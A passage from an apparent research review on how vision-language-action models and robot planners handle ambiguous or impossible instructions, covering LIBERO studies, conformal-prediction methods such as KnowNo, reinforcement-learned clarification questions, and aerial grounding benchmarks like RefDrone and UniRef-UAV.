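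In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with four billion parameters on LIBERO without showing it any instructions. They compared its success rates with those of the same kind of model trained normally.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

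In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so a model can identify the task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, several tasks share the same objects and layout, so only the instruction specifies whether, for example, the bowl goes in the drawer or on the stove. The image-only model succeeded about 10% of the time in this suite, as would a model that always performed the same one of the ten tasks.

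Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, where the image-only model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the normal one in 47.8%. They explain the pattern with a bound from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action a depends on the instruction ℓ once the scene v is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero and the model can fit the training data without using the instruction. If a scene has ten equally likely instructions, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

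These results show that a model can do well on most of LIBERO without language, but not that normally trained models ignore it. The 97.4% on the Goal suite shows that a VLA can learn to follow instructions when its training requires it. But each of those instructions specified one task, so the training contained no examples of how to handle an underspecified instruction.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave normally trained VLAs an empty instruction. The table shows how often the models completed the scene's usual task.

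| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | n/a | n/a |

An empty instruction is an extreme case of ambiguity because it rules out no object. Given one, OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, still put the usual object in the basket 96% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did so in 31.6% of 500 episodes and in 22% of a smaller batch. The models differ too much for a single figure to describe how much VLAs depend on the scene.

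SmolVLA's 0% may be due to the model breaking down on input unlike its training data, so it is not evidence of caution. In a few further trials, the model also failed when given a single token or irrelevant text. A robot that flails or freezes for this reason would probably still act on "pick up the bottle", which looks like a normal instruction.

Changing the instruction had less effect than one would expect. When Grant and colleagues replaced the target's name with another object's, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of episodes in the Object suite. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 when they told it to do the task. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which type of prompt they had received, with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present in the models but often had little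 influence on their movement.

### Going to the usual place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, since success rates can't show which object a robot went for when it failed. They tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They swapped the requested object with another one but kept the instruction the same.

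Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training, although a different object now stood there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 episodes. The instructions were clear, since each fitted exactly one object.

To separate two possible causes, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which they kept the familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, went to the location used in the scene's original task, as though the instruction hadn't changed. π0.5 and two related models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The instruction did affect these three models, but mainly by determining which location from training they went to.

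If a VLA has learned to fetch a bottle from the left side of a table, either habit could lead it to pick the left-hand bottle when there are two. Its choice would then reflect where the bottle stood in the demonstrations rather than any interpretation of the instruction. Such a model might be right nearly every time until someone rearranges the table.

A test in familiar scenes could therefore make a model that ignores the words seem to understand them.

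Zhang and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 fails to find the moved object or finds it and goes elsewhere. The instruction can affect the movement indirectly, by helping the model locate the named object in the image, or directly. Under a stricter count that excluded reaches habit could explain, π0.5 reached correctly in 29 of 200 episodes. Correct reaches fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. So π0.5 could often locate the object, but the direct route sent the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and 199 of 200 reaches were correct.

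This resembles planners that can recognize a second candidate but don't mention it. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one at run time, without retraining the model. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, correct reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. The method should help a robot find the red bottle after someone has moved it, but it offers no obvious way to choose between two red bottles, because both match the name.

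There is less evidence from real robots, but *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that VLAs also choose what to do based on the scene there. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a physical arm, recorded its internal activity during one task and copied that activity into the model during another. After they moved the first task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials and picked up the wrong block if one was there. This shows that the model stores movements as fixed locations. Without the copied activity, however, the arm went to the moved object, so π0.5 can adjust to a small displacement.

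### Instructions that no object fits

More studies have tested VLAs on instructions with false premises than on instructions that match several objects. Hou and colleagues used LIBERO's 40 tasks to write 1,413 instructions that can't be carried out. Some name an object or destination that isn't in the scene. Others contradict themselves, misstate where something is or require something physically impossible. Each instruction appears with and without a prompt to check its premises first, which gives 2,826 tasks.

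Without that prompt, the eight VLAs tested often completed the original task anyway, at rates from 22.5% for OpenVLA to 77.2% for π0.5. When the object or destination was missing, they completed the original task in 64.3% of cases on average by using the familiar one instead.

Most of the remaining cases weren't refusals either. Hou and colleagues looked at failures on tasks that the same model had completed when given a valid instruction. On average, the gripper still moved 59% to 74% as far toward the original target as it had in the successful run, depending on the model, and its movement fell by an average of only 13% to 37%. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot pursues the invalid goal but fails to complete it. Individual failures varied widely, and some may have been closer to stopping. Still, a study that counted every uncompleted task as abstention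 would greatly overstate how often VLAs abstain.

The prompt to check premises didn't reliably help. With it, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but its success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, similar advice raised two planners' abstention rates to around 90%. These VLAs can only output movements, so they can't follow such advice by writing a sentence, as a planner can.

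None of the four kinds of conflict involves several matching objects, so the benchmark does not measure how VLAs handle ambiguous instructions. Its results do suggest that a VLA that acts when no object fits is also unlikely to stop when two do. The planners tested by Yeke and colleagues abstained far less often when several objects fitted than when none did. If VLAs follow the same pattern, they would almost never abstain when several objects fit, but nobody has tested this with ConflictVLA-Bench's method.

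Hsieh and colleagues showed that a VLA can learn to question or decline false instructions. Their system, Instruct-Verify-Act, extends LLARVA, a VLA that generates its actions as text and so can also learn to write replies. They trained it on both valid and false instructions for nine simulated tasks. Some false instructions named a plausible object from another task, such as a safe when the scene had only a jar. The model learned to reply that it saw no safe and to ask whether the user meant the jar. Other false instructions were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model learned to decline them.

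In tests with 25 episodes per task, it detected all the plausible false instructions and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones across tasks. The original LLARVA detected none. The paper gives the improvement in detection as 97.56%, but the abstract in Hsieh and colleagues' official publication record gives it as 58.89%.

The new model carried out 42.7% of valid instructions, compared with 38.7% for LLARVA, a difference that could easily be chance. Its failures on valid instructions include false alarms and clumsy movements, which are not counted separately, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate matters because a model can overuse a built-in way to stop. According to *VLN-NF* (2026), robots that search a building for an object can give up too early when they are given a "not found" action.

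Instruct-Verify-Act also solves an easier problem than choosing between two bottles. It has to detect that the named object doesn't belong in the scene, which in these simple scenes is usually clear from the noun alone. Hsieh and colleagues say their system doesn't explicitly handle ambiguous references. Systems such as Ask-to-Clarify, and others that learn when to ask through reinforcement learning, address ambiguity more directly.

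### Counting wrong picks

No study described here gives a wrong-pick rate for VLAs on ambiguous instructions. Darabi and Trivedi count questions, Lian and colleagues count completed tasks, and Hou and colleagues measure how closely a robot sticks to its original task. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They record where the gripper first closes, which identifies the chosen object even if the robot then drops it, but their scenes contain only one object that fits the instruction.

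Their measure would work for ambiguous instructions if the scene had two matching objects, with one specified as intended, and the intended object was in the usual place in only half the trials. A model that always went to the usual place would then be wrong half the time, as often as one that guessed. Comparing the two halves would tell these models apart, since the first would always be right in one half and wrong in the other.

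Such a test would also need more varied conditions than the existing ones. Nearly all the rates above come from simulation, and the Custom Ambiguity Benchmark has at most six objects in a scene. The VLAs whose sizes Grant and colleagues list have between 450 million and seven billion parameters, and most had extra training on the benchmark's own tasks. This training probably strengthens the tendencies described here. A VLA trained on more varied scenes might depend less on an object's usual place, but it would still need a way to ask which object the user meant.

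## Experiments with robots that can ask questions

A robot that can ask "the van or the pickup?" needs a way to decide when to ask. The simplest is a line in the prompt, as in the test by Yeke and colleagues. Hatori and colleagues' robot asked when the gap between its two best scores was smaller than a fixed margin. Someone has to choose that margin, and a bad choice makes the robot ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing. Researchers have since tried calculating the threshold from past cases and training robots to ask by trial and error.

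### Calculating a threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a shortlist that contains the right option at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues applied it to robot planners in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several possible next actions, such as "drive to the van" and "drive to the pickup", and gives each a letter.
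2. The model chooses the best letter. The probability it assigns to each letter becomes that action's score.
3. The researchers repeat this on calibration examples, for which they know the right action, and calculate a threshold from the scores of the right actions.
4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores at or above the threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user.

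Suppose there are nine calibration examples, and the right actions scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With n examples and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest of these scores, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If the operator tolerates errors in 20% of cases, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.30. The operator says "drive to the vehicle by the wall", and the model gives the van 0.55, the pickup 0.38 and a skip 0.07. The van and the pickup are both above 0.30, so the robot asks. For a more precise instruction, the model gives the van 0.80 and the pickup 0.15, and the robot drives to the van without asking.

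The robot has to ask more questions to achieve a lower error rate. If the operator tolerates errors in only 10% of cases, k is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.10. The pickup's 0.15 now keeps it on the shortlist, so the robot asks about the precise instruction too.

The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the right action at least 1 − ε of the time, provided that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. The right action's score in a new case is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the nine calibration scores, so it has an 80% chance of landing in the top eight and passing the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad at its task, although a bad model will produce long shortlists and many questions.

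The guarantee is an average over all instructions. At a 20% error rate, 200 shortlists in 1,000 may lack the right action. If 100 of the 1,000 instructions are ambiguous, the robot could pick the wrong vehicle without asking in all 100 cases and still meet the target. The guarantee also doesn't limit needless questions, since a robot that always keeps every option meets any target. No threshold can keep the pickup on the shortlist if the model never listed it as an option.

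The guarantee no longer holds when the scenes change. If the calibration examples came from yards with one or two vehicles and the robot moves to a yard with six similar trucks, the model might give each truck a score of about 0.17. None would reach 0.30, so the shortlist would be empty in the most ambiguous scene so far. A new speaker can also break the guarantee. If an operator uses "vehicle" only for vans, the model may give the intended object a low score more often than it did with earlier speakers. New calibration examples would restore the guarantee, but someone would have to collect them for each new yard and operator and record what the speaker meant.

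### How often conformal methods ask needlessly

KnowNo succeeded on 87% of its original test tasks and asked for help on 86%, according to Ivanova and colleagues. When they repeated the test with GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 79% and asked for help on 85%. They count 170 of the 300 tasks in this collection as ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, then even a robot that asked about all 170 ambiguous tasks must also have asked about at least 88 of the 130 clear ones to reach 86%, a false-alarm rate of at least two thirds.

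Those scenes contain only three or four objects. Ivanova and colleagues also tested KnowNo and two related methods on AmbiK, which has about 23 objects per scene and 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous version and a clear one. In 42% of pairs, resolving the ambiguity depends on the user's preference, so the robot should ask. For example, it may be told to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a glass mug and a ceramic one. In the other pairs, it should mostly rely on common sense or knowledge of safety, for example by using the toaster to toast bread.

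LAP, one of the two related methods, also weighs whether each action is possible in the scene. The other, LofreeCP, uses measures such as how often the model gives the same answer when prompted repeatedly, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. The researchers calibrated all three methods on 100 examples, with a target success rate of 80%.

| Method and model | Asked when it should (preference) | Asked needlessly (clear version) |
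|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 2 7B | 56% | 58% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 50% | 52% |
| LAP, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| LAP, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 24% | 34% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 18% | 22% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 99% | 100% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 75% |

No method asked noticeably more often about ambiguous tasks than about clear ones, so asking at random would have worked about as well.

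Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low rates to overconfidence, since the GPT models in particular scored their top option much higher than the rest. But overconfidence alone shouldn't stop a conformal method from asking, because calibration lowers the threshold until enough right actions pass. With KnowNo and GPT-4, the shortlists for clear tasks contained only 9% of the keywords that identify the right action, although the target was 80%. GPT-4's single most likely action covered 69%. Many of KnowNo's shortlists were therefore probably empty, and AmbiK's scoring counts an empty shortlist as not asking.

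The calibration apparently didn't work as intended in these runs, so the zeros are weak evidence against conformal prediction itself. The results for the Llama models with KnowNo are more informative. In those runs KnowNo did trigger questions, but it didn't separate ambiguous tasks from clear ones, presumably because the models' scores were similar for both.

The paper also measures how often the shortlist was longer for the ambiguous version of a task, but these results are hard to use because they are inconsistent. In the table, KnowNo scores between 16% and 40% with a single GPT or Llama model, but according to the text, every method except LofreeCP scores below 10%. The 27% for KnowNo with GPT-3.5 also conflicts with its help rate of zero, which means that its shortlists never held more than one action.

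All four models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may give more useful scores, but the method would still have to be recalibrated whenever the setting changed.

### Rewarding a robot for useful questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a robot in a simulated home to ask questions. In their test, Ask-to-Act, a user says "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" but means one particular cup among several. The robot must explore the home to find the cups. At each step, it either uses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, or asks a yes/no question about an object's colour or type, its location or its size.

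The robot's model, LLaVA-OneVision, has only 0.5 billion parameters. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried actions and received a numerical reward after each one:

reward = success + subgoal + useful question − question over budget − small cost per step

Each term has its own weight. Another language model, Llama 3, identified the useful questions by writing out the best question sequences from a full description of the home and the target. If the user wants one of four cups on the same table, asking about colour may earn a reward, but asking whether the cup is on the table doesn't.

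The table compares the trained robot with GPT-4o and with a copy of the same small model trained to imitate about 40,000 successful examples. "Question ratio" is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed. The new tasks involve harder ambiguities than those in training, such as four cups instead of two.

| System | Success, new homes | Question ratio | Success, new tasks | Question ratio |
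|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete text description | 56.1% | 3.2 | 47.3% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, complete text description and examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text for explored areas and examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

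In new homes, reinforcement learning raised the small model's success rate from 48.2% to 89.8%. It also made the robot ask more questions. For a task that needs two questions, the model trained by imitation asked about three, and the one trained with reinforcement learning asked about five.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also report a second score, which divides each success by one plus the number of missing, surplus and irrelevant questions, so a success with one needless question counts half. In new homes, the imitating model scored 46.9%, almost the same as its success rate, so nearly all its successes used the minimum number of questions. Its needless questions must have come mostly in failed attempts. The reinforcement-trained model scored 63.2% in new homes. On new tasks it scored 32.4%, about the same as the 32.2% for GPT-4o with text for explored areas, so its advantage on those tasks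 disappears once surplus questions are counted.

The comparison with GPT-4o tests several skills at once. With a complete text description and examples, GPT-4o did better than the trained robot, so it could work out what to ask once it knew which objects were there. Its poor result with camera images probably has more to do with seeing and exploring than with asking questions. According to the paper's abstract, the trained model beat all baselines by 19.1 to 40.3 points, which doesn't match these figures.

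The choice of rewards strongly affected both how often the robot succeeded and how many questions it asked. A robot rewarded only for finishing the task never succeeded and never asked a question. With rewards for subgoals but none for useful questions, the robot's success rate in new homes reached 34.9%, but it asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed. Robots trained to do the tasks without asking did little better than random. When the researchers let a robot ask more questions without a penalty, it succeeded more often but also asked more unneeded questions.

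Every task in this test requires at least one question, so the results don't show how often the robot would ask unnecessary questions about clear instructions. A robot trained only on ambiguous requests may well learn to question every request. The robot in the test also used ready-made skills, which avoided the physical errors that a real arm would make.

### What surplus questions are worth

Extra questions would be easier to accept if they prevented many errors. *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 500 searches in simulated buildings. The robot receives a goal such as "find a laptop" and must reach a particular one among several. It can ask what the object looks like, which room or region it is in, which way to go, or whether the object in view is the right one.

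Four earlier navigation systems, all running on the same eight-billion-parameter model, first ran with no limit on questions. They then ran under a protocol that gave them a limited question budget and showed them how much of it each kind of question would use. A search succeeded if the robot ended within 1.5 metres of the right object.

| System | Questions per search, free | Success | Questions per search, priced | Success |
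|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.25 | 26.7% | 3.44 | 26.0% |
| MapGPT | 8.87 | 15.9% | 3.28 | 16.5% |
| NavGPT | 9.02 | 14.8% | 3.21 | 14.3% |
| COIN | 9.06 | 18.6% | 2.61 | 13.0% |

GTA, MapGPT and NavGPT asked about 60% fewer questions, and their success rates changed by less than one point, so most of their questions had been unnecessary. COIN's success rate fell by 5.6 points, probably because it stopped asking for directions altogether. It had asked for them 3.58 times per search when questions carried no penalty.

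Zhao and colleagues' own system, TANDEM, succeeded in 35.3% of searches, asking an average of 3.57 questions. When it got a full description of the object at the start but could not ask questions, it succeeded in 20.0%. A robot with that description has little need to ask which object the user means, so much of the 15-point gain probably came from help with something else. About 2.25 of the 3.57 questions were about the region or the route. These results are therefore better evidence about asking for directions than about resolving an ambiguous description.

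The pattern was different for questions that check whether the object in view is the right one. TANDEM asked these 0.05 times per easy search and 2.60 times per hard one, a difference Zhao and colleagues link to the number of similar objects. In their scoring, such a check carries the smallest penalty of any question, reducing the credit for a success by about 10%, while a request for directions reduces it by about 21%. The penalties reflect how informative each kind of answer is, as rated by a language model from human navigation texts. They don't measure how much a question bothers people.

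### Whether models can use the answers

A well-timed question only helps if the model can use the reply to identify the object. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested this with pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes called tangrams. A "Director" knows which picture is the target, and a "Matcher" has to find it among 12 to 18 similar ones. GPT-5.4 played the Director, using descriptions from conversations in which people had matched the pictures successfully. Eight models took turns as the Matcher, under four conditions:

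- a full description and no questions;
- a full description, with questions allowed;
- only the least informative detail from the description, with questions allowed;
- no description at all, only yes/no questions.

The table gives the share of correct matches for five of the eight models.

| Matcher | Full description | Full, may ask | One detail, may ask | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
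| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

In the third condition, which is closest to "the vehicle by the wall", the models got one vague detail and could ask questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did at least as well this way as with a full description, so strong models can apparently recover missing information by asking. GPT-5.4 Mini, which asked the fewest questions, dropped by almost 11 points. Wang and Rambow didn't test the vague detail without questions, so it is unknown how much asking helped.

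All eight models did worst when they had to get the whole description by asking, even though they asked the most questions in that condition. The number of questions doesn't explain the failures, because four or five well-chosen yes/no questions can separate 18 pictures and the Matcher had ten turns per target. Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked more questions than GPT-5.5 in this condition and did slightly worse.

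Even in each model's best condition for each set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.8 points below the human matchers, and GPT-5.5 averaged 25.3 points below. The people talked freely, so there is no human result for yes/no questions alone, and people might find that condition hard too.

The models' stated confidence usually exceeded their accuracy, especially when they started with little or no information. A robot that asks only when it feels unsure would therefore ask too few questions when it needs them most. The models also rarely changed an earlier choice, doing so 49 times, in under 2% of matches. In 26 of these cases they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in five they did the reverse.

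### Looking at one candidate at a time

A Matcher sees all the pictures together, but a robot moving through a building often sees one candidate at a time. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in a test called QAsk-Nav. The model receives a description and then a series of pictures of similar objects, with the target last. For each picture, it can accept the object, reject it or ask a question. A simulated user, who can see the target, answers the questions. One wrong decision ends the episode, so the model must reject every lookalike and accept the target to finish.

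| Model | Episodes finished | Questions per picture | Finished, object type only | Finished, most detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.3% | 2.74 | n/a | n/a |
| AIUTA | 19.9% | 1.15 | 28% | 13% |
| Light-CoNav | 33.2% | 0.20 | 3% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 27.6% | 0.12 | 1% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 0.96 | n/a | n/a |

Light-CoNav is a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that Zorzi and colleagues trained on examples of when and what to ask. The original model asked the most questions and almost never finished an episode. After training, it finished a third of episodes and asked over 90% fewer questions.

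Most of that success came from descriptions that already contained the distinguishing details. When the description was only "bed", Light-CoNav finished 3% of episodes. Zorzi and colleagues observe that Light-CoNav and Qwen3-VL 30B tended to decide immediately in these cases instead of asking. The first bed the robot sees matches the word "bed", and nothing in the picture indicates that another bed exists. AIUTA, an older system that questions itself before deciding, finished 28% of these episodes but took about three minutes per episode, compared with about one second for Light-CoNav.

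The number of questions a robot asks is useful only alongside the errors those questions prevented. Zorzi and colleagues treat fewer questions as better. By that measure Qwen3-VL 30B looks best, although it hardly ever finished an episode when the description was vague. Gemini 3 Flash asked about eight times as many questions and finished more than three times as many episodes.

Good questions also have limited effect when the rest of the robot is weak. In full navigation trials with detailed descriptions, Light-CoNav reached the right object in 10% to 14% of episodes and asked about 1.5 questions per episode.

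### Answering the question or brushing it aside

In *OntoPlan*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that used GPT-4o, once with a user who answered its questions and once with a user who didn't. The planner worked from a complete list of the objects in a building, so it didn't have to find them with a camera. They gave it ten ambiguous instructions, such as a request to bring the book the user was reading yesterday to "my room". The list didn't show which book or room the user meant, so the planner could only ask or guess.

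In one run, a person answered the planner's questions. In the other, each question got the same automatic reply telling the planner to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions.

| | Plans that could be carried out | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Answers from a person | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With the automatic reply, the planner produced at least seven plans that the robot could execute but that led to the wrong result. A test that checked only whether plans could be executed would have scored these as successes. Real answers prevented most of the errors, although two plans still missed the goal.

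Nam and colleagues warn that ten tasks are too few for statistical claims. A difference of seven tasks out of ten is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The main results also don't report how often the planner asked about the 150 ordinary instructions in the same study. The planner succeeded on 89% of those when its questions got the automatic reply, so few of them can have depended on an answer.

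### Differences between simulated and real users

Apart from the person in the OntoPlan test, the users in these experiments were programs given information about the target. In Ask-to-Act, a language model answered from a list of facts about the object, and in QAsk-Nav, from a picture of it. Real users can be wrong, like the people in Dogan and colleagues' study who misremembered where objects were. Such a user might confidently but wrongly say that the cup is on the kitchen counter, and the robot would then rule out the right cup.

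Small error rates add up over several questions. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the robot needs three answers, all three are right only 86% of the time. A robot that treats every answer as certain would then often bring the wrong object, even if its questions were sensible.

Zorzi and colleagues found similar performance with their simulated user and with human answers, which supports using simulated users for short questions about an object in view. But when Wang and Rambow replaced GPT-5.4 as Director with a smaller Gemini model, accuracy fell by 1.1 points if the Matcher already had a full description and by 3.5 points if it had only one detail. The quality of the answers apparently matters more when the first instruction is vague. The Matchers also generally did better with descriptions written by a model than with those written by people. Tests in which a model plays the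 user may therefore overstate how well robots understand people.

The content of the question also matters. If a yard contains two white vehicles, asking "is it white?" doesn't help the robot choose between them. With eight equally likely trucks, the robot needs three questions if each one halves the candidate set, but an average of 4.4 if it points at one truck after another. AmbiK's test of conformal methods scores whether the robot asks, but not how it words the question. The robot can use its shortlist to word the question, as in "the van or the pickup?", but if the right vehicle isn't on the list, the user has to notice and reject both.

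None of these experiments measured how people react to being questioned repeatedly. At KnowNo's minimum false-alarm rate of about two thirds, an operator who gave 1,000 instructions, 100 of them ambiguous, would face about 600 needless questions and at most 100 useful ones. With at most one question in seven being necessary, the operator might reasonably start answering without looking, or tell the robot to proceed without asking.

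OntoPlan's automatic reply resembles that second response fairly closely. The planner responded to it by guessing, and usually guessed wrong. A robot that stopped when the user refused to answer would have avoided most of those errors but left the tasks undone.

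## Tests on aerial images and drones

Most of the robots and models described so far looked at household objects from close range. A drone above a car park sees many small, similar vehicles. Aerial benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find what a clear description refers to, and many models do badly even at that. A limited search found no study that counts how often a drone, given a singular description that fits several objects, picks one without flagging the ambiguity. The closest is a 20-trial experiment in which a real drone had to find "the box" among several.

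### What changes from above

When the operator sends a drone to the vehicle by the wall, the first difficulty is that each vehicle covers few pixels. *RefDrone* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of drone photographs in which 31% of the objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Many models also shrink the image before processing it, which removes more detail. The table shows how accurately five systems located objects of different sizes. The first four had extra training on the benchmark, while RDAgent combines GPT-4o with a separate object detector.

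| System | Small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.7% | 10.6% | 30.2% |
| GLIP | 2.7% | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 8.6% | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| NGDINO | 10.8% | 23.4% | 40.1% |
| RDAgent | 32.5% | 48.0% | 47.2% |

A model that misses the pickup can't notice the ambiguity, a problem that AmbiVer probably also had indoors.

The view from above also hides many of the marks people use to tell vehicles apart, such as number plates and lettering on the doors. Colour and position remain visible, and 69% of the descriptions in RefDrone mention a colour. But "the van with the dented door" may fit only one of two vans, and a drone that can't see either door can't tell which one is meant. A clarification question then helps only if the answer mentions something visible from the air.

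Direction words depend on the drone's heading. If the drone faces north with the van to the west and the pickup to the east, the van is on its left. After the drone turns to face south, the pickup is on its left. An operator looking at a map with north at the top would still call the van the left-hand one. "Behind the van" is also ambiguous, since it can mean near the van's rear or on the far side of the van from the drone.

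People often direct drones with words whose meaning depends on which way the drone is facing. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Aerial Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, collected conversations in which one person guided another who was flying a simulated drone. Directions relative to the drone, such as "turn right", appeared in 82% of the rounds of dialogue. Compass directions appeared in 30%, and 17% had both. When Fan and colleagues trained models on whole conversations, they added the drone's heading to the text, because "turn right" means something different each time the heading changes.

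Finally, counting the candidates in view doesn't reveal the ambiguity if the intended vehicle is outside the picture. With a camera pointing straight down, doubling the drone's height covers four times the ground but leaves each vehicle a quarter of its pixels. The drone may therefore have to fly high to count the vehicles and then low to tell them apart.

### Plural descriptions and ambiguous ones

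A plural description such as "the white cars" tests counting, because the speaker wants every match, as in gRefCOCO. "The white car" tests ambiguity if several white cars are in view but the speaker means only one.

The two large aerial benchmarks with varying numbers of targets both test counting. RefDrone has 17,900 descriptions, of which 11,362 refer to several objects and 847 to none, which leaves 5,691 that refer to one. *UniRef-UAV* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 156,987 queries about 48,470 images: 110,869 with one target, 34,616 with several and 11,502 with none.

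Both benchmarks were designed to exclude ambiguous descriptions. For RefDrone, GPT-4o grouped related objects and wrote a description for each group. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o then checked that the description fitted only those objects, and people reviewed the results. Tian and colleagues told their annotators to write descriptions that uniquely specified the chosen object or objects. Some ambiguous descriptions probably remain, but nobody has labelled them.

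Some of the 847 "no-target" examples in RefDrone may be mislabelled and fit several objects rather than none. Descriptions that repeatedly failed the checks became "no-target" examples, and one reason for failing was fitting too many objects.

Tian and colleagues also removed another kind of ambiguity. Some of their queries consist only of a reference picture, for example of a white van. If several vans match the picture, the model cannot know which one the user means, so the team left out all picture-only queries with several targets. Those queries would have resembled the case of the van and the pickup, with a picture instead of words.

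### How models did on UniRef-UAV

A model scores on a query only if it returns exactly the right set of boxes, or no boxes if the query has no target. The table shows results for text queries. Only the last two systems were trained on the benchmark.

| Model | Exactly the right boxes, target present | No box, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.4% | 84.0% |
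| GLM-4.6V | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| MM-GroundingDINO | 12.7% | 96.4% |
| SimVG | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, trained | 32.0% | 49.2% |
| UAV-URNet, trained | 52.8% | 96.4% |

Tian and colleagues don't report separate scores for queries with one target and queries with several, or how often a model returned one box when several objects fitted. SimVG and two similar models always do this, because they are designed to return one region per query.

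The scores of the other models don't reveal it either. About 24% of the text queries with a target have several targets, so a model that always returned one correct box would score about 76%. The best model scored 52.8%, which it could have reached without getting any of the queries with several targets right. A model that finds 11 of 12 white cars also gets the same score for that query as one that finds only the first.

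The results are clearer for queries whose target is absent. Five of the six general-purpose models that Tian and colleagues tested returned an empty list for at most 12.2% of these queries, although the published prompts allow that answer. The planners that Yeke and colleagues tested also acted on most instructions with a missing referent, so the weakness extends beyond indoor scenes.

A high score for absent targets doesn't always indicate good judgement, as MM-GroundingDINO's low score on the other queries suggests. Tian and colleagues also count any reply their software can't read as an empty list, so a badly formatted answer is marked correct when the target is absent.

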